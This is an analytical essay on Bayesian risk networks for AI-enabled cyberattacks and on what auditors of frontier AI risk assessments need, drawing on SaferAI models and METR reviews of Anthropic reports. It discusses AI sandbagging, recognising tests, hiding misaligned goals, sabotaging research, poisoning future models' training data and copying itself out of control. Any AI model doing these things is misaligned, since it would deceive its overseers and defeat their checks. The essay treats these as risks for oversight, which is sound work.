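An outsider can recalculate a network exactly and still not know where its inputs came from. In a network for frontier AI, many inputs start as scores on capability tests, which people or programs have to interpret and turn into probabilities. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published a detailed example. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and published them partly so that experts could find where they disagree.

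### From a scenario to an annual loss

Each of the nine models covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack, from amateurs sending phishing emails to state espionage. The result is an expected annual loss:

loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The team divides an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumes that an attack succeeds only if every step does. It first estimates each factor for attackers without useful AI, mainly from crime statistics and past cases. One outside expert reviews each of these baseline estimates.

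The network uses two benchmarks as risk indicators to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve a particular task and all easier ones. Nine of the 43 human experts the team approached did this for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert gave 50 estimates, in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the estimates for the other eight scenarios, playing five invented security professionals.

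In the Bayesian network, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors. Software picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Using one expert at a time preserves some of the dependence between factors. Suppose one expert thinks AI will change neither the number of attackers nor the number of attempts each makes, and another thinks it will triple both. On average, attacks then increase by a factor of (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Picking an expert separately for each factor would give 2 × 2 = 4.

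The attack itself is simple enough to model with a fault tree. With a successful attack as the top event, the tree has one minimal cut set, which contains all the steps. The network adds the benchmark scores as shared causes. Neither score has a parent, so if an analyst enters uncertain scores for a future AI, the network treats them as independent. But an AI that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on the other.

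### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. Expected losses were even higher for an AI able to solve the hardest tasks in the models. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and uncertainty generally grew with AI capability.

For the ransomware scenario, the average increase based on the human experts' estimates was above the middle half of the results, so a minority of high estimates raised the average substantially. For example, if eight experts expected losses to double and one expected them to rise a hundredfold, the average would be almost 13 times the baseline. A reviewer should therefore ask for the result to be recalculated with each expert left out in turn.

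Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because many of the probabilities had little room to rise. Two people who picked numbers at random between 80% and 100% would differ by less than 7 percentage points on average. Quantities such as the number of attackers have no such ceiling, and Claude's estimates of them were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The experts' increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's.

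In the models, AI also reduces the expected loss from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's view that current AI tools can hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the ranges it gave. The method calculates the mean of a quantity as (low + 4 × most likely + high)/6. In the small-company ransomware baseline, the most likely number of attacking groups is 10, with a range of 1 to 40. If 1 and 40 are used as the low and high values, the mean is 13.5. An estimator who kept 10 as the most likely number but narrowed the range to between 8 and 12 would reduce the mean to 10 and the expected loss by 26%.

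### One probability, from benchmark to loss

In the small-company ransomware scenario, attackers have a 60% chance of gaining initial access without AI, with a range of 25% to 90%, assuming they have already found a vulnerable application. The team drew on reports about software vulnerabilities, but noted that one detailed report gave no success rates for attacks, so the 60% is largely a judgement.

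To estimate how AI affects this step, the team first had to convert a BountyBench result into a capability level. The best system it knew of, an OpenAI coding agent, had solved five tasks. BountyBench does not rank tasks by difficulty, so the team combined several rankings made by a language model. (Murray and colleagues report four rankings in their cyber paper and three in their methodology paper.) The solved tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in a list of 47, and these ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the team modelled the AI in the network as able to solve task 14 and everything easier.

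The AI had solved only two of those 14 tasks, and task 14 was not one of them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect, since AI systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The choice of rule matters a great deal. For Cybench, the team counted the solved tasks instead of adding their ranks. The table applies three rules to the same BountyBench result. The last column gives the hardest of the network's ten tasks at or below the resulting level.

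| Rule | Level reached | Task entered in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the ranks, as the team did | 14 | 14th |
| Count the solved tasks, as for Cybench | 5 | 3rd |
| Take the hardest solved task | 41 | 40th |

The version for human experts, who considered only five of the ten tasks, also contains an inconsistency. The team listed a task involving a program called LibreChat as rank 13, but its own table ranks that task 16th. If 16 is right, the task is too hard under the team's rule, and the network should have used the task ranked 3rd. Several BountyBench tasks involve LibreChat, which may explain the confusion.

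The next link is an expert's answer. Suppose an expert thinks that AI at this level raises the chance of initial access from 60% to 75%, and that each successful attack costs $500,000. The 75% and the cost are invented. The other figures below are the team's most likely baseline values.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 75% |
| All steps before the ransom demand | 6.4% | 8.0% |
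| Attempts a year (10 groups × 200) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Successful attacks a year | 128 | 160 |
| Annual loss | $64 million | $80 million |

In the full model, the other factors also change with AI, and each one has a range.

The team published its reasoning for this baseline, so a reader can find links that the network leaves out. The figure of 200 attempts combines three estimates. Two of them, 350 and 400, assume that about 10% of attacks succeed. The third, 150, came from the time an attack takes, and the team gave it more weight. The steps in the table multiply to a success rate of only 6.4%, which would raise the first two estimates to roughly 550 and 625. A reviewer who changes the probability of success should therefore also reconsider the number of attempts, although the network has no arrow between them.

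### The question behind each step

Multiplying the step probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that all earlier steps succeeded. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes the estimates as conditional on previous steps. But in Murray and colleagues' cyber paper, experts condition each step only on the one before it, on the grounds that an attack fails if any step fails. This justification is insufficient because success at an earlier step can change the probability of a later one, even when the step just before the later one is known to have succeeded.

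Suppose half of all companies have weak security. Steps 1 and 3 succeed 90% of the time against weak companies and 10% of the time against strong ones, while step 2 always succeeds half the time. The true probability of success is

0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.205.

An expert who considers only the previous step would give 0.5 each time, for a total of 0.125. If the question makes clear that the attacker succeeded at both earlier steps, the expert should answer 0.82 for step 3, which gives the correct total. This is another reason to record the exact wording of each question.

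The method also leaves out leak probabilities. Murray and colleagues made this choice for simplicity and acknowledge that some routes to success may be missing. (Their printed formula for an AND gate gives a probability of 1 when none of the required steps has happened. The attack calculation multiplies the steps directly, so this slip should not affect it.)

### What an outsider can reconstruct

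| Link | What SaferAI published | What a full reconstruction also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The nine scenarios and the principles for choosing them | The rejected combinations, with reasons |
| Baseline | One baseline in full, with sources, and summaries of all nine | The same detail for every scenario |
| Benchmark result | The task rankings, the solved tasks and the conversion rule | The logs of the test runs and the separate rankings |
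| Human estimates | Group statistics and a merged summary of the discussion | Each expert's answers to every question, from both rounds |
| Claude's estimates | The model's name, the five roles, and the values and summarised reasons for one scenario | The exact model version and every raw answer |
| Network and sampling | The structure and the types of distribution | The model file, the fitted distributions and the random seed |

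Murray and colleagues also promised to release their code, prompts and an interactive display of the results, which would fill some of these gaps. Individual experts' answers are especially important because the sampling uses one expert at a time. Nobody could tell from group averages alone whether the expert who expected the most attackers also expected the most damage.

Researchers can easily ask Claude for new estimates, but the original ones may be hard to reproduce. Murray and colleagues used a setting that deliberately varies the answers, and a developer may withdraw the model. The descriptions of the five roles also contain an error. One is headed "Security Software Developer" but describes a compliance officer, and a reader cannot tell from this which description Claude received.

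### Does a benchmark show what attackers would gain?

The team considered about two dozen benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they were multiple-choice or relied on another AI for scoring. None of the benchmarks it used measures skill at deceiving or pressuring people, so experts had to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations from its performance on hacking tasks. Many of the human experts found this hard, and some pointed out that an AI trained heavily on technical problems may be no better at persuasion.

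The number of attackers may depend even less on technical skill. Some experts argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is being accepted by it, and one operation had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Benchmark scores don't measure whether someone would be accepted. Jackson and colleagues likewise think benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, not how likely or harmful its use would be.

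An uplift study measures the gain more directly by comparing how well people perform a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before such studies and compare them with the results. This would test a few of the network's links, such as whether AI helps novices gain access more often, without waiting for real attacks. It would not work for state espionage, where nobody can recruit realistic participants, or for AI that does not exist yet.

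### Can experts interpret the score?

Some experts seem to have had difficulty making the estimates. One gave a value for a factor that was a third of its baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task on a benchmark, from the easiest to the hardest. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were far from the others without appearing less certain. They were not necessarily wrong, since the group could have been wrong instead.

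Claude sometimes predicted that attackers would gain less from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve an easier task. These predictions are inconsistent, because in the question the AI that solves the harder task can also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that Claude may have judged how relevant each task was, or that their own difficulty ranking may be wrong. Humans saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

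The method is also circular, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's score set the "state of the art" level on Cybench, and the same model then estimated how dangerous an AI at that level would be. Jackson and colleagues warn that such models' estimates may become biased as the models become more capable and more aware of evaluations. Checking the estimates with a different developer's model would help, but both models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

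Murray and colleagues also ran a small test in which a cybersecurity expert reviewed 12 baseline probabilities. The researchers had falsified three of these, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who notices only 37% of such errors would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. The test did not check whether the expert would notice missing steps or arrows.

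### Saturated benchmarks, new models and hidden capabilities

A benchmark becomes saturated when AI systems solve nearly all of it. The network's highest level corresponds to task 38 of 42 in the team's Cybench list and to the last BountyBench task. The network gives any AI beyond that level the same estimate, however capable it is. The figures for "state of the art" AI are also more than a year old, and such figures go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues record that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those tested in 2025.

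When a new AI model replaces an old one, an analyst can enter its benchmark score without questioning the experts again. But the experts' answers also depend on defences and criminal markets, and a new score would not correct an outdated estimate of damage. For example, ransom payments involving LockBit, a ransomware operation, averaged about $53,000 per US attack between 2020 and 2023. In 2025, after police had disrupted the operation, its affiliates received about $5,000.

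A score can also be too low because the testers did not draw out the AI's best performance, or because the AI deliberately performed badly (sandbagging). An AI that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Murray and colleagues assume in their models that the evaluations are accurate, but they point out that such a failure would be a massive common cause of underestimation across all the risk models, and that its probability could matter more than any other parameter.

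Suppose each of nine scenarios has an expected loss of $100 million if its score is right and $300 million if the score is too low, and each score has a 20% chance of being too low. The expected total is $1.26 billion whether the errors are shared or independent. But the chance that the total is $2.7 billion is 20% if one faulty evaluation affects every scenario, and about one in two million if the errors are independent. An auditor who looked only at the expected total would miss this difference.

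### Later models

Two 2026 proposals address some of these problems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which shares several authors with the workshop paper, proposes a Bayesian network for deciding when a cyber risk has crossed a threshold that requires action. According to Jackson and colleagues, it includes defences as variables and represents them in more detail than SaferAI's models do. It also combines several kinds of evaluation, on the grounds that no single benchmark is enough to show whether an AI has crossed the threshold. But this makes elicitation harder. With two benchmarks of five levels each, an expert would face 25 combinations for every factor, so ten factors would require 250 estimates instead of the 50 needed with one benchmark. Adding an intermediate variable for overall capability could reduce that number, but someone would have to justify its link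 to each benchmark.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies SaferAI's method to cyber and biological misuse to set thresholds that allow comparisons between companies. The cyber model uses public incident data and tests on simulated networks. For biological risks, there was too little evidence to support even a minimum figure. Publishing that finding helps an auditor more than publishing a precise estimate without an adequate source.

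Murray and colleagues describe an earlier approach to biological risk, by Luca Righetti, that avoids the benchmark link. It starts from a hypothetical study result, such as a ten-point rise in the share of science students who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and estimates how much that would raise the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. Experts must still judge how the result for students applies to attackers, but the starting point would be a measured change in what people can do.

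Risk models are harder to build this way for loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system escapes human control. These scenarios have no AI-free baseline to adjust, so experts would have to estimate the whole probability. Jackson and colleagues add that the lack of historical parallels makes it difficult even to list the scenarios. Murray and colleagues believe their method could cover them but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

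### A provenance record with an expiry condition

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted assumption tracking, which would also show maintainers which assumptions new information had undermined. The record below tracks assumptions for initial access. It extends the earlier record for a single table row with an expiry condition and a link to the evaluation. The baseline, solved tasks and conversion come from SaferAI's work, and the remaining entries are illustrative.

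| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Probability of initial access, given a vulnerable application and success in all earlier steps |
| Baseline | 60%, range 25% to 90%; sources, their dates and the reviewer's comments |
| AI model version | Exact version, tools, instructions and safeguards |
| Evaluation run | BountyBench version, date, full logs and computing budget; tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 solved, with up to three attempts each |
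| Trust in the run | Efforts to get the best performance, and any signs that the AI recognised the test |
| Conversion | Sum of ranks, giving task 14; other rules give tasks 3 and 40 |
| Elicitation session | Date, exact question, and each expert's answers and reasons |
| Value in use | 75%, with its range and the method of combining answers |
| Other uses of the run | Every other parameter and scenario that depends on it |
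| Expiry | The conditions below, and the person responsible for checking them |

Each part of the record should have its own expiry conditions. The evaluation run expires when the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards, or when someone finds a way to make the model perform much better. The results of the elicitation session can stay valid across several AI models, but they expire when an AI solves the hardest task the experts considered, or when an uplift study gives a result outside the ranges the experts gave. The baseline expires when attacks or defences change substantially, for example after a widely used security product starts blocking the attack.

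Workshop participants generally preferred such triggers to a fixed calendar alone. A final date is still useful in case nobody notices a trigger. When a condition is met, the software should flag the parameter and every result that depends on it until someone reviews them. If the problem is that the AI recognised the test, the maintainer can use the "other uses" field to find which scenarios share the error.

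## What an auditor of a frontier AI risk network needs to see

As of December 2026, the main rules and commitments on frontier AI call for risk assessments but do not specify which kind of risk model developers should use.

| | Legal force | What the developer provides | Role of outsiders | Modelling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | A report on each AI model, with estimates of the probability and severity of harm | Independent evaluators test the AI, with some exceptions | "State of the art", undefined |
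| California's SB 53 (2025) | Law | A published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The developer discloses how far third parties took part | None |
| White House accord (2026) | Nonbinding | An internal safety team and minimum internal controls | An external auditor by 31 December 2026 | None in the published milestones |

Murray and colleagues list the four kinds of risk that the EU code covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers may give their estimates in words, such as "moderate". They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

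Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is nonbinding, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

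All three therefore permit a Bayesian network but don't require one. An auditor who starts work this month will have to decide what to ask for.

### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, has reviewed several risk assessments by the developer Anthropic. In October 2026 it examined the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developer did not intend. That part is a written argument, not a Bayesian network, but an auditor of a network would face many of the same problems.

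Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

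An auditor needs to know whether an argument's conclusion depends on the AI model's limited capabilities or on its safeguards, because the next model may be more capable. With a network, the auditor could set capability to a higher level and see how much protection the safeguards would still give.

Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, most of which express likelihood in words. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It rests on four weaker claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they are sufficiently independent. Suppose the initial probability of misalignment is 20%, and two kinds of evidence always look reassuring for an aligned AI but only 30% of the time for a misaligned one. If the two are independent, reassuring results from both lower the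 probability to 2.2%. If a misaligned AI that passes one always passes the other, for example because it recognises tests, the probability falls only to 7.0%. Anthropic lists unexpectedly common awareness of tests among the limitations of its argument. A Bayesian network would need a variable for this awareness, with arrows to each kind of evidence it affects, and an auditor could check how strong those effects were.

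Three of METR's reviews in 2026 show how much access and redaction can vary.

| Subject | What METR saw | Effect of the redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI (March) | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Five redactions, with little influence on METR's conclusions |
| Misalignment (October) | The internal report only | Withheld examples lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring |
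| Faster AI research (November) | A private report and extensive other data | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In March, being able to question Anthropic gave METR information that the finished report did not contain. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports that several objections became less serious or disappeared after Anthropic supplied more information. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the AI's ability to carry out hidden tasks. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in other experiments.

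The November case, described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), involved much heavier redaction. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected important evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check METR's interpretation of it, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

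A summary can also mislead without any false statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic publicly put the speedup at less than a factor of 2, but its private central estimate was just below 2 and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, which is 1.5% below 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the AI models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

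### The auditor's file

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, doubts that auditors can verify much yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that investigators should focus on producing and publishing evidence. A risk network would make the claims more precise, but its numbers may still have little evidence behind them. The file below is meant to show an auditor both the claims and how well supported they are.

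| Item | Contents | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Question and scope | The harm, attackers, period and AI versions covered; the acceptable limit; the pathways left out | Someone uses a probability for one attack as if it covered a year |
| Structure | A definition of each variable, and reasons for the arrows and the important missing arrows | The model treats two safeguards as independent because different teams built them |
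| Probability tables | Every row, any formula, and the provenance records | An analyst counts a missing answer as "no" |
| Runnable file | The model, software version, settings and expected results | The published figure came from an older version |
| Change log | Each change, its reason, and the result before and after it | The developer lowers an estimate after the result exceeds the limit |
| Sensitivity report | The changes that would alter the decision | The developer presents a result just under the limit as comfortably safe |
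| Dissent | Objections from experts and reviewers, with the developer's replies | An average conceals an expert's view that a variable makes no sense |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The events that would make the conclusion invalid, and who watches for them | The developer reuses an old result for a more capable AI |

The scope can matter as much as any number in the tables. In the two-safeguard example with the unseen technique, a single attack has a 3.25% chance of causing harm. If ten unconnected attackers each try once, the chance that at least one causes harm is 28%.

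The miscounted answer is a real case that METR (2026) found in Anthropic's February report on automated research, which summarised a small staff survey about the use of an AI model. METR also criticised the survey's size, framing and choice of answers. It accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. An auditor of a network would need the individual responses to catch a miscount like this, because a missing answer and a "no" look the same after an analyst has combined them into a probability.

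A large network has too many missing arrows for anyone to justify each one. The most important are those between events that must all happen for the harm to occur, because wrongly assuming that these events are independent usually makes the harm look too unlikely. If the events are the failures of six safeguards on a pathway, there are 15 pairs to justify. Eight such pathways would have at most 120 pairs, which is a long but feasible list. The auditor can then check a random sample of the other pairs.

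A change log should include versions that the developer tried and rejected. If a modeller builds five defensible versions and submits the one with the lowest estimated risk, the result will be biased even if every number in the file has a good source. METR set a useful precedent with its review of the February report, publishing both the original and the updated version with an appendix on the differences.

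An overall verdict can easily hide reviewers' disagreement with particular claims. In its March review, METR rated the reasoning, the information and its agreement separately for each claim. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Reviewers of a network could rate each probability table and each important missing arrow in the same way.

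Anthropic's sabotage report gives an example of conditions of withdrawal. It listed "load-bearing" claims, which determine whether the assessment also applies to later AI models. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. One of the report's eight pathways was sabotage of research inside other developers, and the argument that this was unlikely would be much weaker if those developers relied heavily on Claude. A developer that repeated only its capability tests would not find out whether this claim still held, because it concerns customers rather than the AI itself.

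### An audit that finds the common cause

Suppose a developer submits the simple version of the two-safeguard network. The first safeguard is the AI's training to refuse harmful requests, and the second is a filter that checks its answers. Each fails 10% of the time, there is no arrow between them, and the calculated probability of harm is 0.01 per attack, below the developer's limit of 0.02. The details and test results in this example are invented.

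The auditor reruns the file and gets 0.01. The provenance records are also in order. Hired attackers made 1,000 attempts against each safeguard separately, and 100 succeeded in each case.

The network has no arrow between the two safeguards, and the stated reason is that different teams built them. The auditor asks what the teams had in common and learns that both trained their safeguards on the same library of known attacks, so an attack unlike anything in the library might defeat both safeguards.

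Before asking for more tests, the auditor checks whether a link between the two safeguards could change the decision. If each safeguard has a failure probability of 0.1, the probability that both fail can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, depending on how their failures are related. That range includes the limit of 0.02, so adding the missing arrow could change whether the estimate meets the limit.

The auditor next asks the developer to take the 100 attacks that beat the first safeguard and try them on the second. If the safeguards were independent, about ten would succeed, but 32 do. The chance of 32 or more succeeding if the safeguards were independent is less than one in ten million, so they are almost certainly linked.

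To find out why, the auditor sorts the attacks by whether their technique was in the library.

| Technique | All attacks on the first safeguard | Beat the first safeguard | Also beat the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the library | 900 | 45 | 2 |
| Not in the library | 100 | 55 | 30 |

In separate tests, the second safeguard failed 5% of the time against techniques in the library and 55% of the time against others. It failed at nearly the same rates against the replayed attacks, 2 out of 45 and 30 out of 55. So once the auditor knows whether a technique was new, knowing that it beat the first safeguard helps little or not at all in predicting whether it beats the second. If 50 of the 55 new attacks had also beaten the second safeguard, the auditor would have to look for another common cause.

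The developer adds the variable for an unseen technique, and the probability of harm rises to 0.0325, well over the limit. Adding the new techniques to the library may stop those attacks, but the variable is still necessary because attackers will invent others. The probability of harm would stay below 0.02 only if less than 5.8% of attacks used unseen techniques. The developer can add that threshold to the conditions for withdrawal if it can monitor how often attacks use unseen techniques. Real attackers may use new techniques more often than the hired ones did.

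The audit would have been much the same if the developer had submitted a fault tree with two basic events under an AND gate, because it depended on the question about the missing arrow and on access to the individual attacks. With only the diagram and the two failure rates, the auditor could have calculated the range from 0 to 0.1 but could not have narrowed it.

### Trees for the pathways and a network for dependence

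A developer could also submit a hybrid, with a fault tree for each main pathway to harm and a small Bayesian network for the causes they share. Specialists could check the trees in their own fields, much as the FAA's experts reviewed aviation accidents one scenario at a time. The auditor could use each tree's minimal cut sets to find the smallest combinations of events that would cause the harm, then check the network for links between those events.

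The combined calculation is simple if there are few shared causes. For the two safeguards, software solves the tree once with the unseen technique present and once with it absent, then averages the two results, weighted by the probability of each case. Five yes/no shared causes give 32 combinations to solve, and 20 give about a million, so models with many shared causes may need sampling or a different method.

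Dependence between pathways has a different effect from dependence within one. Suppose each of eight pathways has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.7%. If they always happen together, it is 1%, but that is also the chance of all eight. Assuming independence between pathways therefore usually overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, but it can greatly understate the chance of several together. The network in a hybrid should prioritize causes that affect more than one event in the same pathway.

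A single network is better for learning from incidents. If both safeguards fail, an unseen technique becomes the likely cause, and the network immediately updates every other pathway in which that technique matters. With a hybrid, somebody has to make sure that evidence from one tree reaches the network and then the other trees. One pathway may also lead to another. Anthropic's sabotage report lists eight pathways, including an AI poisoning the training data of future models and an AI copying itself out of the company's control. A later AI trained on poisoned data might be more likely to escape, and separate trees would leave out that link.

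Developers can submit the hybrid of fault trees and a network of shared causes for specialists to read, and a single merged network for calculation. Software can produce the merged network by converting the trees into network variables and joining them to the network of shared causes. It should regenerate the merged network whenever the hybrid changes, since two versions that people edit separately will eventually differ. The auditor would check that both versions give the same results. Submitting both versions seems the better default for AI misuse, where attacks have recognisable steps. For loss of control, where pathways are harder to list and may feed into each other, a single network may be easier to keep consistent.

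### Confidential and dangerous details

A risk network that is more useful to an auditor may also be more useful to an attacker. A sensitivity report ranks the changes that would most increase the risk, and minimal cut sets show which combinations of failures an attacker needs. Publishing the successful attacks from the audit above would help attackers even more.

A developer can give different readers different versions of the file. The public version might contain the scope, the diagram, the general results and a description of each redaction. The auditor would get the complete file, while a few people with suitable clearance would examine the most dangerous attack details on the developer's computers. At least one outsider still needs to read those details, because METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring depended on examples the public never saw.

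METR judged the redactions in the sabotage report by their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affected any substantive disagreement. With a network, an auditor can partly calculate whether missing information has that effect. Suppose the public version of the corrected two-safeguard network hides how often each safeguard fails against an unseen technique, but gives each safeguard's overall failure rate of 10% and the 10% share of attacks that use such techniques. If these techniques are at least as effective as others, readers can only tell that the probability of harm is between 0.01 and 0.1. The limit of 0.02 is inside that range, so the redaction matters. The auditor could then report that the hidden number puts the result above the limit, without revealing the number.

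A general statement about redactions also helps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

### Who pays for access and who controls it

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still considers METR too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably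 disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

METR's published criticisms are evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. But in its March, May, October and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. METR may be right, but a lenient reviewer would also have agreed each time, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct without seeing the evidence. Cotra argues that publishing evidence and methods lets other scientists judge the evaluators. Her own team's Hugging Face report explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

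An auditor's contract with a developer can matter as much as friendships between them. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. It did not do so or redact anything, and METR's conclusions did not change before publication. But if companies can veto reviews, the public will see only the ones they allow. For the November assessment, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. An auditor of a risk network should at least be able to disclose redactions and report any request for data that the developer refused.

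An auditor can also lose independence by suggesting a missing variable and later reviewing the network that contains it. It is then partly assessing its own work, which the NRC's rules for nuclear peer reviewers forbid. A developer can reduce this problem by having a different organisation audit the next version. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, so it may have some choice, although a replacement would need the same access and enough expertise in the relevant risk. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may find mistakes but cannot count as an independent audit.
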